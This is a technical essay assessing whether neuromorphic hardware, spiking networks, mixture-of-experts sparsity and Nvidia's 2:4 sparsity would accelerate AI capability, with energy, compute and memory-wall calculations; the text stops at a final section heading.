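# Whether neuromorphic and sparse hardware would speed the growth of AI capability

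## The question, the hardware and how a chip could affect AI progress

Neuromorphic hardware consists of computer chips whose circuits copy features of nervous systems. Most of these chips place memory next to the computing circuits and compute only when a signal arrives. Sparse hardware is a related category of chips, or software on ordinary chips, that skip the parts of a neural network that contribute nothing for a given input. For decades neuromorphic engineers worked mostly on sensors, robots and models of the brain. In recent years some of them have turned to large language models, and some advocates now expect brain-like hardware to make AI capability grow faster. Whether they are right depends on both the chips and what drives AI progress.

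The hope that neuromorphic hardware could speed up AI progress starts with how little power the brain uses. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), lists 17 to 20 watts for a human brain and 700 watts for a single Nvidia H100, the kind of graphics processor (GPU) on which developers train most large models. The largest data centres draw hundreds of megawatts, and a 200-megawatt site uses as much power as ten million brains. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, by Patel and Singh (2026), cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres' electricity use will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to around 950 in 2030. If electricity limits developers, a chip that did the same work with a hundredth of the energy would matter a great deal.

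The comparison proves that general intelligence is physically possible on 20 watts. It doesn't show which trait of the brain makes it so energy-efficient, or whether a chip with that trait could run the models that developers build. A brain and a data centre also do different jobs. In *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning*, Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021) rank the brain first for energy efficiency, but they acknowledge that none of them can imitate Shakespeare as well as GPT-4.

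### Matrix multiplication and the memory wall

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, x, and puts out another list, y. To compute each output, the layer first takes a weighted sum of the inputs, using weights that are adjusted during training. With inputs 1 and 2 and weights 0.5 and −1, the sum is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. The layer then applies a function f to the sum. A common choice of f turns negative values into zero, so the output here would be 0. Each output has its own row of weights, and together the rows form a matrix W, so the layer computes y = f(Wx).

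A language model does this for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. It uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion weights, so it performs roughly 350 billion operations per token.

The weights sit in separate memory chips (DRAM), and moving them to the processor takes far more energy than computing with them. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts a 16-bit arithmetic operation at about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and a DRAM access at about 5 picojoules per bit. Fetching a 16-bit weight therefore takes 80 picojoules, while the multiplication and addition together take 0.3, a ratio of about 270. Patel and Singh also report a large gap, with 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for a 64-bit access and a few for an operation, though their numbers describe a much older generation of chips.

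GPT-3's weights fill 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each. By these figures, the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.05 joules, while fetching all the weights takes about 14 joules, as much as a brain uses in 0.7 seconds.

Fetching data takes time as well as energy, and processor speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth, the rate at which data arrives. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Processors therefore sit idle while they wait for data, a limit engineers call the memory wall. Brains also use a lot of energy for communication. Katti and colleagues cite an estimate that the grey matter of the cortex uses about 3 watts, of which 1.67 go to communication and only 0.05 to computation.

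How much the memory wall matters depends on how often the processor can reuse each weight it fetches. If it handles 1,000 tokens together, it fetches each weight once, and the energy spent fetching that weight falls from 80 picojoules per token to 0.08, less than the arithmetic uses. Training works this way because all the tokens of a text are known in advance and can be processed in parallel. Reading a prompt does too, and Ma and Patterson describe it as similar to training and often limited by arithmetic. When writing an answer, however, the model must finish one token before starting the next, so for a single user the processor fetches the full set of weights for every token.

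Chip designers have exploited data reuse for years. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, explains that the matrix unit of Google's TPU, the company's own AI chip, uses each piece of fetched data more than 100 times. *Energy awareness in low precision neural networks* (2022) calculates that arithmetic can take 48 to 9,677 times as much energy as memory movement. The argument is sound for workloads with heavy reuse, but that range is a poor guide to running a language model, because the paper defends a method that reduces arithmetic but uses more memory, and it came out before chatbots made token-by-token generation a large part of the world's AI computing.

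Companies that serve many users at once also share each fetched weight among them. But every conversation has its own key-value cache, a stored record of its earlier tokens, and Patel and Singh point out that the model must reread this cache at every step, however many users share the weights. A chip that cuts memory traffic can therefore help a good deal with running models but, on the face of it, less with training them.

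### Spiking neurons and event-driven computation

Neuromorphic engineers attack the traffic by changing the unit of the network. In a spiking neural network a unit builds up an internal value over time and sends a short pulse, a spike, when that value crosses a threshold. The standard model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its ancestry goes back to 1907, when Louis Lapicque stimulated the nerve of a frog's leg and found that it behaved roughly like a resistor and a capacitor. Eshraghian and colleagues write the version for computers as

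$$U[t] = \beta\,U[t-1] + W X[t] - \theta\,S[t-1]$$

where U is the internal value (the membrane potential), X the input, W its weight and θ the threshold. S is 1 if the neuron spiked at a step, which happens when U exceeds θ, and 0 otherwise. The factor β, a little below 1, is the leak: without fresh input U drains away. The last term lowers U by the threshold after a spike.

Their sample code sets β = 0.9, W = 0.5 and θ = 1. Starting from U = 0, with an input spike at each of the first three steps and none at the fourth, the neuron goes through these values:

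| Step | Input X | Left after decay | Added by input | Reset | U | Spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | no |
| 2 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.95 | no |
| 3 | 1 | 0.855 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.355 | yes |
| 4 | 0 | 1.22 | 0 | −1 | 0.22 | no |

Because each input is either 0 or 1, the chip adds the weight or does nothing, and never has to multiply. This saves some energy, but not as much as skipping inputs that stay at 0, because arithmetic already used little energy and the chip still has to read the weight of any input that spikes. It doesn't have to read the weights of the other inputs. If 20 of a layer's 1,000 inputs spike at some step, the chip reads 2% of the weights. This is event-driven computation, in which the hardware does work only when a spike arrives or an input changes. Some cameras also work this way. Each pixel in a dynamic vision sensor, or silicon retina,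 sends data only when the brightness changes.

The saving depends on the total number of spikes a task takes. A network that needs 50 steps for one answer, with 2% of its inputs active at each step, reads as many weights as an ordinary network does in a single full pass. Networks that engineers train in the ordinary way and then convert to spikes risk losing the saving because, according to Patel and Singh, they typically need many steps to approximate the original network.

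### Learning beside the memory

Brains also change their connections without any central bookkeeping, as far as anyone can tell. Donald Hebb, a Canadian psychologist, proposed in 1949 that a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. As a formula:

$$\Delta w = \eta \cdot x \cdot y$$

Here Δw is the change in the weight, x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron, and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. With η = 0.01, x = 1 and y = 0.5, the weight rises by 0.005. If activities are never negative, weights can only grow under this rule, so practical versions add decay or a ceiling.

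Spike-timing-dependent plasticity is the timed version of the rule. A connection strengthens if the sender spikes shortly before the receiver, and so may have helped to cause its spike, and weakens if the sender spikes shortly after. The effect fades as the gap between the spikes widens, usually along an exponential curve. For example, with a maximum change of 0.01 and a time constant of 20 milliseconds, the connection gains about 0.006 if the sender leads by 10 milliseconds and loses the same amount if it trails by 10. A chip can do this without storing a list of spike times. It keeps a trace for each neuron, a number that jumps at every spike and then decays, so its value shows how recent the last spike was. Intel's Loihi chip uses such traces, and in the chip layout that Davies (2018) presented, each core's learning circuit is next to the memory that holds its weights.

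Backpropagation, the standard method for training AI models, has a formula that looks almost the same:

$$\Delta w = -\eta \cdot x \cdot \delta$$

The term δ replaces the receiver's activity y and measures how much the receiver contributed to the error in the network's final output. To calculate δ, the computer must start from that output and pass errors back through every later layer, using each layer's weights. It must also store each x from the forward pass until the errors return.

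That is tolerable on a GPU because the weights and stored values share one large memory and the processor handles them in bulk. On a chip with memory scattered among a hundred or more small cores, every update would send traffic between cores, which the design is meant to avoid. Hebb's rule fits such a chip because x and y are both already at the connection. Eshraghian and colleagues similarly argue that local error signals in general shorten the distance a signal must travel across the chip.

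Hebb's rule has no term for error, so it strengthens connections between neurons that are active together whether or not the network's answer was right. Researchers have devised compromises, such as giving each layer its own error measure, and some match backpropagation on simple tasks. Eshraghian and colleagues concede that backpropagation still reaches higher final accuracy, and most of the alternatives struggle in networks with many layers. Chip designers have mostly accepted this, and Katti and colleagues find that most neuromorphic processors run models trained elsewhere, on GPUs or other conventional machines.

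### From Carver Mead to language models

Carver Mead, an engineer at Caltech, started the field in the late 1980s. He wanted to use the physics of a circuit to compute. A capacitor that charges and leaks behaves like the neuron in the table above, and an analogue filter can be built from two components where a digital one needs dozens of logic blocks. But analogue parts drift and differ from one another, and many later designers used digital circuits while keeping the rest of Mead's programme.

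IBM's TrueNorth, unveiled in 2014, was the first famous neuromorphic chip. DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded it through SyNAPSE, a programme to build computers with an architecture like the mammalian brain's. TrueNorth had a million digital neurons and 256 million synapses (connections) across 4,096 cores, and ran on 65 milliwatts. IBM has since retired it.

Intel followed with Loihi, which Mike Davies and colleagues described in *Loihi* (2018). They called programmable learning rules the chip's most important new feature. Their main result was on LASSO, a statistical problem whose solutions are mostly zeros. Loihi's energy-delay product, which is energy multiplied by time, was more than 1,000 times lower than a CPU's. A chip that used 32 times less energy and took 32 times less time would reach that figure, so it does not imply a thousandfold energy saving. The comparison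 also favored Loihi, because a CPU is a general-purpose processor and the task suited a chip that skips zeros.

Loihi was also small. Intel lists 128 cores, each with up to 1,024 neurons and 128 kilobytes of memory for synapses, or about 16 megabytes in all. Holding GPT-3's 350 gigabytes would take about 21,000 chips. Intel did not design Loihi to hold such a large model. Its *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2* reports that the company made the chip available to outside researchers from 2018 as an experimental platform.

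Work on language models came later. Patel and Singh describe SpikeGPT, which has at most 216 million parameters (weights), as the first generative language model made entirely of spiking units. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) lists language models on Loihi 2, Intel's successor to Loihi, among the recent achievements of neuromorphic hardware. But Patel and Singh judge that no current neuromorphic chip can run a leading language model.

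### How a better chip could speed up progress

AI capability here means what the best models can do. It grows mainly because developers use more training compute (the total arithmetic that goes into making a model), find algorithms that get more out of the same arithmetic, and gather or generate more and better data. They spend money on all three, and the most on compute.

A chip would affect AI progress mainly through compute. If it performs more operations per dollar, the same budget trains a larger model. If it performs more operations per joule, the gain is certain only where electricity is the bottleneck, and a developer who is short of chips or money benefits much less. Making models cheaper to run can also help training. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt a task many times and rewarding the good attempts. The models generate these attempts token by token, which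 is the kind of work the memory wall slows most.

Local learning rules would affect AI progress in a different way. If a model with Hebbian memory learned a skill from fewer examples, the gain would come from algorithms and data, and it could appear on a GPU just as well. Energy efficiency and sample efficiency (how little data a learner needs) are separate properties, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Advocates of brain-like hardware sometimes conflate them because brains have both.

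The claimed gains can be enormous. For example, Katti and colleagues relay a claim that a spiking method cuts computational resources 10,000-fold. Four questions help in judging such figures, and they apply to each case below.

1. Does the gain hold on the large models that lead the field? Small networks fit into memory on the chip, which removes the memory wall before any brain-like feature has done its work. A gain at 200 million parameters may vanish at a trillion, where the model spans many chips and the traffic between them dominates.

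2. Does it help training, or only running a finished model? Cheap running makes AI more widely available and supports some kinds of training. But if a developer must still train the model on GPUs by backpropagation, the main cost of making a more capable one stays where it was.

3. Did the researchers measure it against a current accelerator, that is, a GPU or other chip specialised for neural networks? Old or small opponents flatter a new design. In the table that Katti and colleagues compile, the H100 performs 5.65 trillion operations per second per watt and SpiNNaker2, one of the most advanced neuromorphic chips, 6.4, while Loihi 2 reaches 15. These are peak ratings, which leave out much of what event-driven designs save, but they are a long way from the gap between a data centre and a brain. The H100 is also two generations old, as Nvidia has since moved on to its Blackwell and Rubin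 designs.

4. Has a leading developer used it? Those companies have every reason to want cheaper compute, and they do not buy only from Nvidia: Google builds its TPUs and Amazon its Trainium chips. Their absence is weaker evidence than a failed test would be, because software and habit also keep them on familiar hardware. Patel and Singh report that GPUs still take about 80% of the revenue from AI accelerators, and Katti and colleagues, who favour neuromorphic computing, think it unlikely that racks of neuromorphic chips will work alongside Nvidia's GPUs in data centres any time soon.

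## Mixture-of-experts models: sparse activation on ordinary accelerators

Sparse activation is the most widely adopted brain-like trait in AI. Developers of leading language models already use it on ordinary GPUs. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of each layer into many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token, leaving the rest inactive. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro et al., 2025) traces the idea to Jacobs and colleagues, who in 1991 combined several expert networks with a gating network that chose among them.

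In a language model, the experts replace the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each token by itself and holds most of the weights. The attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, stays the same.

### How the router picks experts

The router is a small matrix with one row per expert. Multiplying the token's vector x by each row gives every expert a score. The k experts with the highest scores form a set S, and the software sends x to the chips that hold them. Each chosen expert e computes an output f<sub>e</sub>(x), and the layer adds these outputs up, giving more weight to experts with higher scores. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, write this as

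$$y = \sum_{e \in S} p_e\, f_e(x)$$

where p<sub>e</sub> is the weight of expert e. One common way to get the weights is to apply a softmax to the chosen scores s, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_e = \frac{\exp(s_e)}{\sum_{j \in S} \exp(s_j)}$$

A layer might have eight experts and use two of them for each token. If the experts' scores for a token are 0.2, −1.1, 2.0, 0.5, −0.4, 1.0, −2.3 and 0.1, the layer uses experts 3 and 6, which have the highest scores. A softmax over those two scores gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 3 outputs 4 and expert 6 outputs −2 (real outputs are lists of thousands of numbers), the layer's output is 0.73 × 4 − 0.27 × 2 = 2.38. The chips don't use the other six experts' parameters for this token.

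During training, backpropagation adjusts the router and the two experts that took part. If an expert happens to get more tokens early on, it improves faster, so its scores rise and it gets even more tokens, while other experts barely train. A popular expert also slows the whole machine, because the other chips have to wait for the one that holds it.

Developers therefore add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective. A common version is

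$$N \sum_{e} F_e P_e$$

where N is the number of experts, F<sub>e</sub> is the share of tokens that went to expert e, and P<sub>e</sub> is the average probability that the router gave it. In a layer that picks one of eight experts per token, the penalty is 1 if the tokens spread evenly and 8 if every token goes to the same expert with full probability. Some developers also cap the number of tokens an expert may take. Neither method is foolproof. Tao and colleagues describe a training run in which the penalty improved while the imbalance got worse, a failure they call Token Gerrymandering.

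### A trillion parameters, 52 billion at a time

Mistral Large 4 is a recent example. Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters in total, of which 52 billion are active for any one token. Four of the model's 128 experts work on each token, along with a shared expert that works on every token, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

These numbers give an estimate of each expert's size. The total and active parameter counts differ by 998 billion, which is the combined size of the 124 experts not used for a given token, so each expert has about 8 billion parameters, summed over all layers. The four selected experts account for 32 billion of the 52 billion active parameters. The remaining 20 billion, which include attention, the router and the shared expert, are used for every token, so each token uses 3% of the selectable experts but 5% of the model's parameters.

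A comparison in Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* shows that other developers of open models have made similar choices. It lists 49 to 52 billion active parameters for the October preview of Mistral Large 4, but the table below uses Mistral's own later number.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Share active |
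|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 104 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,050 | 52 | 5.0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1,000 | 42 | 4.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 | 40 | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 | 16 | 2.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 | 18 | 5.6% |

Mixtral 8×7B, an earlier Mistral model that Patel and Singh list, had 12.9 billion active parameters out of 46.7 billion, or 28%. Developers have since made their models considerably sparser.

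Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for backpropagation. Mistral Large 4 has 52 billion active parameters, so training it takes about 310 billion operations per token. A dense model of the same total size, which would use all its parameters for every token, would take 6.3 trillion, or 20 times as many.

The real saving is less than twentyfold, because a parameter used on 3% of the tokens contributes less than one used on all of them. A dense model with far fewer parameters could therefore match Mistral Large 4.

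### The saving at equal quality

A fair way to compare a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one is to estimate how much computation the dense model would need to become equally good. Researchers usually measure a model's quality by its loss, a number for how badly it predicts the next token. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) define efficiency leverage as the training computation of a dense model divided by that of a mixture-of-experts model with the same loss. A leverage of 2 means that the sparse model reached that loss with half the computation.

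Tian and colleagues at Ant Group in China trained more than 300 models to see what the leverage depends on. In one set of experiments, they kept the computation per token fixed and enlarged the pool of experts, so that the share of active experts fell from 100% to 0.8%, and the loss fell throughout. They also split the experts into smaller ones and used more of them at once, which reduced the loss up to a point, after which it rose again.

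From these runs they predicted a leverage of more than 7 for a larger model. They then built one with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active, and trained it on the same trillion tokens as a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. The sparse model took about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations to train and the dense one about 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup>, by the six-operations rule. The sparse model finished with a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on a set of benchmarks.

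Its total parameter count was about 21 times its active count, almost the same ratio as in Mistral Large 4. A comparison at equal size would therefore have overstated the saving threefold. The test used a single pair of models from a team that was developing its own sparse models, but the team made its prediction before the test, which strengthens the evidence.

Other comparisons gave smaller savings. Tian and colleagues mention DeepSeekMoE, which matched a 7-billion-parameter dense model with 2.8 billion active parameters, a ratio of 2.5. *The qs Inequality* (Adhinarayanan and Jayasena, 2026) used published losses for DeepSpeed-MoE, an older model family, to estimate how large a dense model of equal quality would be. The estimates were 5.3 times the active size for a model with 350 million active parameters and only 3.7 times for one with 1.3 billion. These estimates are shaky because they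 rest on a curve so flat that a 1% change in loss corresponds to a 14% change in model size.

The drop from 5.3 to 3.7 seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found that the leverage grows with the training budget. Ludziejewski and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two results. They cite earlier work in which the benefit of experts shrank as the model grew with the amount of data fixed, and rose as the data grew with the model size fixed. A larger training budget normally increases both model size and data, which would affect the benefit in opposite directions.

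Their own study covers more than 280 training runs, with up to 2.7 billion active parameters. For a given amount of computation, more experts always lowered the loss, provided that the developer also adjusted the model size and the amount of data. For a budget of 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the best dense model by their formula has 18.8 billion parameters and trains on 89 billion tokens. The best model with 32 experts has 12.2 billion active parameters and trains on 137 billion tokens, so it needs about 55% more data to make full use of the budget. Tian and colleagues also found that the best sparse model is smaller and trains on more text. A developer who is short of good data rather than computation would gain less than these savings suggest.

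### What the hardware has to supply

All these figures are counts of operations, but developers pay for time on GPUs. GPU time tracks the number of operations fairly closely for dense models, but less closely for mixture-of-experts models, because the chips must also store the idle experts, move tokens around and run many small matrix multiplications in place of a few large ones.

Patel and Singh point out that all the experts must stay in memory, since any of them may be needed for the next token. At 16 bits per weight, Mistral Large 4 fills 2.1 terabytes, of which a single token uses about 0.1. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, puts the version compressed to 4 bits at about 610 gigabytes, which requires four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 data-centre GPUs. Training needs much more memory because the chips also hold gradients and the optimiser's records for every parameter. A common recipe uses a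 total of 16 bytes per parameter, or about 17 terabytes for this model.

Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated how a memory limit changes the best design. For a training budget of 10<sup>24</sup> operations and a model that must run on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes, the best design by their formula is a dense model. With eight H100s, it is a model with 16 experts. Sparse activation cuts arithmetic by using more memory, so it helps only when the developer has memory to spare.

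A large model's experts are spread across many GPUs. In every layer that has experts, each GPU sends its tokens over the links between chips to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts, then gets the results back. The next layer can't start until the results arrive.

Each expert needs a large batch to use the GPU efficiently. If 4 of 128 experts process each token, a batch of 1,024 tokens gives each expert an average of only 32, so the GPU reuses each weight it fetches much less.

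*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper on Nvidia's own training software, reports that matrix multiplication took about 70% of the running time for Llama-3 405B, a dense model, and less than 50% for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. Nvidia has no obvious reason to exaggerate this difference. *EMO* (2026) reports that going from 8 experts to 128 with the same active parameters raised the time for a training step by 8% for a model with 1.1 billion active parameters, and by 72% for one with 4 billion.

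If multiplication fills 50% of the time instead of 70%, each useful operation takes 1.4 times as long, and a sevenfold saving in operations becomes a fivefold saving in time. With the 72% slowdown, the saving in time would be about fourfold. Both slowdowns come from models other than those Tian and colleagues compared, so four to five is a rough estimate, but it is probably closer than seven to what a developer would gain.

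Better software recovers some of the loss. Tao and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, found that training slowed as they added experts, even though the useful work per token hardly changed. Their old software, written for dense models, kept gathering weights from other GPUs and then discarding them. The new version leaves the experts in place and moves only the tokens. With a 1.2-trillion-parameter model on 512 B300 GPUs and 8-bit arithmetic, it reached 858 trillion useful operations per second on each GPU.

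Lautier reports that Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip ran at the Allen Institute's rate and Mistral used 20 trillion tokens (an assumed round number), the run would take about 22 days. A dense model of equal quality would need four to five times the GPU time, or three to four months on the same chips. Real runs on thousands of GPUs lose some speed to communication and failures, so both runs would take longer than these estimates.

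The newest hardware for such models is the rack-scale system. An ordinary AI server joins eight GPUs with fast links and reaches other servers over a slower network, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 GPUs with fast links in a single rack. Each GPU in the rack holds about two of Mistral's 128 experts, compared with the 16 it would hold in an eight-GPU server. This leaves more memory for users' conversations, and each expert receives tokens from many more users at once.

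Nvidia announced support for Mistral's previous flagship, Large 3, which has 41 billion active parameters out of 675 billion. It said that combining the model with its rack-scale system lets companies deploy and scale very large models efficiently. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the size of the gain can't be judged without a baseline. The Allen Institute's independent tests ran on ordinary eight-GPU servers, so training at a trillion parameters doesn't require a rack-scale system, though one may well be faster.

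### Running the finished model

Sparse activation helps a lot with the memory wall when serving a single user. Fetching only the 52 billion active weights takes about 4 joules per token, compared with 84 joules for all 1.05 trillion, assuming the 80 picojoules per 16-bit weight used earlier for GPT-3.

With many users, however, tokens go to different experts. Suppose 128 users each wait for one token and the router spreads the tokens at random. Together they will use about 126 of the 128 experts, so the chips must fetch nearly the whole model. Each expert's weights are then used for only four tokens on average, whereas a dense model's weights would be used for all 128.

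Adhinarayanan and Jayasena, of the chip company AMD, built their argument on this effect. If s is the share of experts that work on a token, and q is the ratio of an equally good dense model's size to the active part of the sparse model, the sparse model fetches 1/(qs) times as many feed-forward weights per token as the dense one. Mistral Large 4 has s = 4/128. If the sevenfold figure held for it, q would be 7 and the sparse model would fetch about 4.6 times as many weights. The idle experts also take up memory that could hold key-value caches, so the same machine can serve fewer users at once. They calculate that a dense model as good as DeepSeek-V3 would produce 4.5 times as many tokens per second in conversations of 128,000 tokens.

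That result comes from a model of the hardware, and nobody built the dense model used for comparison. The formula also fails for small batches. With one user, the sparse model fetches only four experts, far less data than the dense model's weights. Under the same assumptions as above, Mistral Large 4 would fetch less than its dense equivalent for batches of up to about a dozen tokens. With thousands of tokens in a batch, arithmetic becomes the limit, and the sparse model has about seven times less of it to do. The sparse model is at a disadvantage between these two ranges. Long conversations can put a server there because their caches leave room for few users, while a rack with more memory and more users can move it back to larger batches, where the sparse model does better.

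Adhinarayanan and Jayasena conclude that developers might train a mixture-of-experts model and then distil it, which means training a dense model to imitate the sparse one. The open models in the table above remain sparse when users run them, so their developers evidently find sparse models acceptable for deployment too.

### How brain-like the design is

In 2021 Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, announced a project called Pathways. He argued that people use only the relevant parts of the brain for a given task, and that AI models should likewise stop using the whole network for everything. On this view, a mixture of experts saves work in one of the main ways the brain does.

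Engineers who work on mixture-of-experts models tend to explain the design with reasons that don't depend on how the brain works. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena describe it as a way to make training efficient, and Tao and colleagues describe it as a way to add parameters without increasing the computation per token.

The engineers' account fits the details better. A chosen expert uses all its weights, as any dense network does (skipping individual zeros is a separate technique). The router compares all the experts' scores at a fixed step and picks the highest, while a neuron fires when its own input is strong enough. The weights are stored in memory chips separate from the processor, and the model learns by backpropagation. The model does resemble the brain in that most of it is idle at any moment, which is where the saving comes from. But this gives little support to neuromorphic chips, because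 developers got the saving without them.

### Scale, training, baseline and adoption

Sparse activation clearly works on the largest models, since Kimi K3, which uses it, has 2.8 trillion parameters, but the size of the saving at that scale is less certain. Patel and Singh give an outside estimate of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations for training GPT-4, some 2,000 times as many as Tian and colleagues used for their sparse test model. In Tian and colleagues' formula, the leverage grows with the budget, so sparse models would pull further ahead each time developers spend more. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical analysis, identifies conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constants of the scaling law, not its exponents. The saving would then be a one-time gain, and further spending would help sparse and dense models about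 equally. Settling this by experiment would be expensive, because someone would have to train a very large dense model just for comparison.

The gain from sparse activation applies to training, unlike most of the savings that neuromorphic designers claim. It is smaller when a model generates long answers for a moderate number of users, and it can also be smaller when a model generates practice attempts during training.

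The baseline is also sound because both models in these comparisons can run on the same GPUs, so the gain doesn't depend on a comparison with old or weak hardware. However, the gain is often measured in operations when it should be measured in hours.

The leading developers of open models have largely settled on this design. Companies with closed models rarely publish their architecture, but Patel and Singh note reports that GPT-4, released in 2023, was already a mixture of experts. If those reports are right, several years of measured AI progress already include much of this saving, and adding it to a forecast would count it twice.

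## Fine-grained sparsity: skipping individual zeros

Expert routing skips weights in blocks of millions, while brains and neuromorphic chips skip them one neuron at a time. In those systems, a silent neuron saves work wherever it is. Language models also contain many zeros at this finer scale. In some, more than 90% of the values inside a feed-forward layer are zero for any given token. An accelerator that skipped the zeros would do less than a tenth of the multiplications that use these values, but a GPU usually runs no faster when they are zero.

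### Why scattered zeros rarely help a GPU

A GPU gets most of its speed from matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. The software cuts each matrix into tiles, small blocks of numbers, and a tensor core multiplies whole tiles at once. Multiplying by a zero inside a tile takes as long as multiplying by any other number. The GPU saves time only if it can skip the whole tile, which requires every number in it to be zero.

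If 90% of a layer's activations (the values it passes on) are zero, in random places, a group of 16 activations has an 18.5% chance (0.9<sup>16</sup>) of being all zero. For a group of 64 the chance is about 0.1%, and for a 16-by-16 tile it is about two in a trillion. Even if 99% of the activations were zero, only 8% of those tiles would be all zero.

The software can instead pack the nonzero values together and record where each one belongs, but the records take up memory. If half of a matrix's 16-bit values are zero and each remaining value needs a 16-bit position, the packed matrix is as large as the original. Packed values also fit tensor cores badly, so the work often moves to the GPU's general-purpose cores. If those are ten times slower, skipping 90% of the multiplications saves no time. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language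 Models* that the official GPU programs for sparse operations can often run slower than the dense ones.

Zeros speed up a layer more when they come in blocks. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) reports tests on layers in which only 5% of the values in the sparse part were nonzero. With the nonzero values in blocks of 16 by 16, the layer ran 1.49 times as fast as a dense one. Blocks of 32 by 32 raised this to 1.87, and blocks of 64 by 64 to 2.33. The layers also had a small dense part, so skipping the zeros could not have made them 20 times as fast. But the zeros in a trained network don't fall into square blocks on their own, and a developer who forces them into blocks has to delete some useful values.

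### Two of every four

Nvidia's compromise is the 2:4 pattern, which its data-centre GPUs have supported since the A100 in 2020. In every group of four consecutive values, at most two may be nonzero. The chip stores those two with a 2-bit position for each, picks out the matching inputs and does two multiplications instead of four.

For example, a group of weights might be 0.8, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.6. The developer keeps the two largest in magnitude, 0.8 and −0.6, and sets the others to zero. With inputs 1, 2, 1 and 1, the exact sum is 0.3 and the sparse sum is 0.2. Training can teach the network to tolerate such errors, up to a point.

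In theory, 2:4 sparsity doubles the speed of a matrix multiplication. Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues (2026), in *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond*, measured speedups of 1.4 to 1.5 times at Meta. They estimate that using it for all the feed-forward multiplications would make training a 405-billion-parameter model only 1.2 times as fast, because the rest of the model would not speed up.

When a trained model generates an answer, the memory wall is usually the main limit, so the saving in memory matters more. Four 16-bit weights take 64 bits, while keeping two of them and storing their positions takes 36, so the speed-up is at most 1.8 times. With 4-bit weights, the group shrinks only from 16 bits to 12, and the limit falls to 1.3 times.

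Nvidia's ratings for its newest chips no longer show a full doubling either. The table gives peak speeds in petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second), taken from Nvidia's comparison of its Hopper and Blackwell chips and its specifications for Rubin.

| Chip | Number format | Dense | Sparse | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 8-bit | 2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Blackwell | 8-bit | 5 | 10 | 2.0 |
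| Blackwell | 4-bit | 10 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 4-bit | 15 | 20 | 1.3 |
| Rubin | 4-bit | 35 (training) | 50 (inference) | 1.4 |

The 50 petaflops that Nvidia advertises for Rubin is a sparse rating, as Nvidia discloses in a footnote to the specifications. For 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, Nvidia lists only dense speeds.

Rubin also applies the pattern to attention. Attention first scores each earlier token against the current one. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and a second multiplication uses the weights to add up the values stored for those tokens. Nvidia says Rubin can compute all the scores and then keep two of every four, which halves the work in the softmax and the second multiplication. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) relays the company's claims that these later steps run about twice as fast and that most models need no retraining.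 Nvidia's evidence on accuracy was its own benchmark results and a pair of images, which ServeTheHome called a single handpicked data point.

Some software has moved away from 2:4 weights. vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models, no longer supports a format that combined 2:4 weights with low-precision numbers, according to LLM Compressor's documentation page *int4 Weight Quantization of a 2:4 Sparse Model*. The small saving at 4 bits may be part of the reason. The PyTorch project, which develops the standard software library for neural networks, still recommends the combination but concedes that GPU libraries need to support it better.

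### Setting weights to zero

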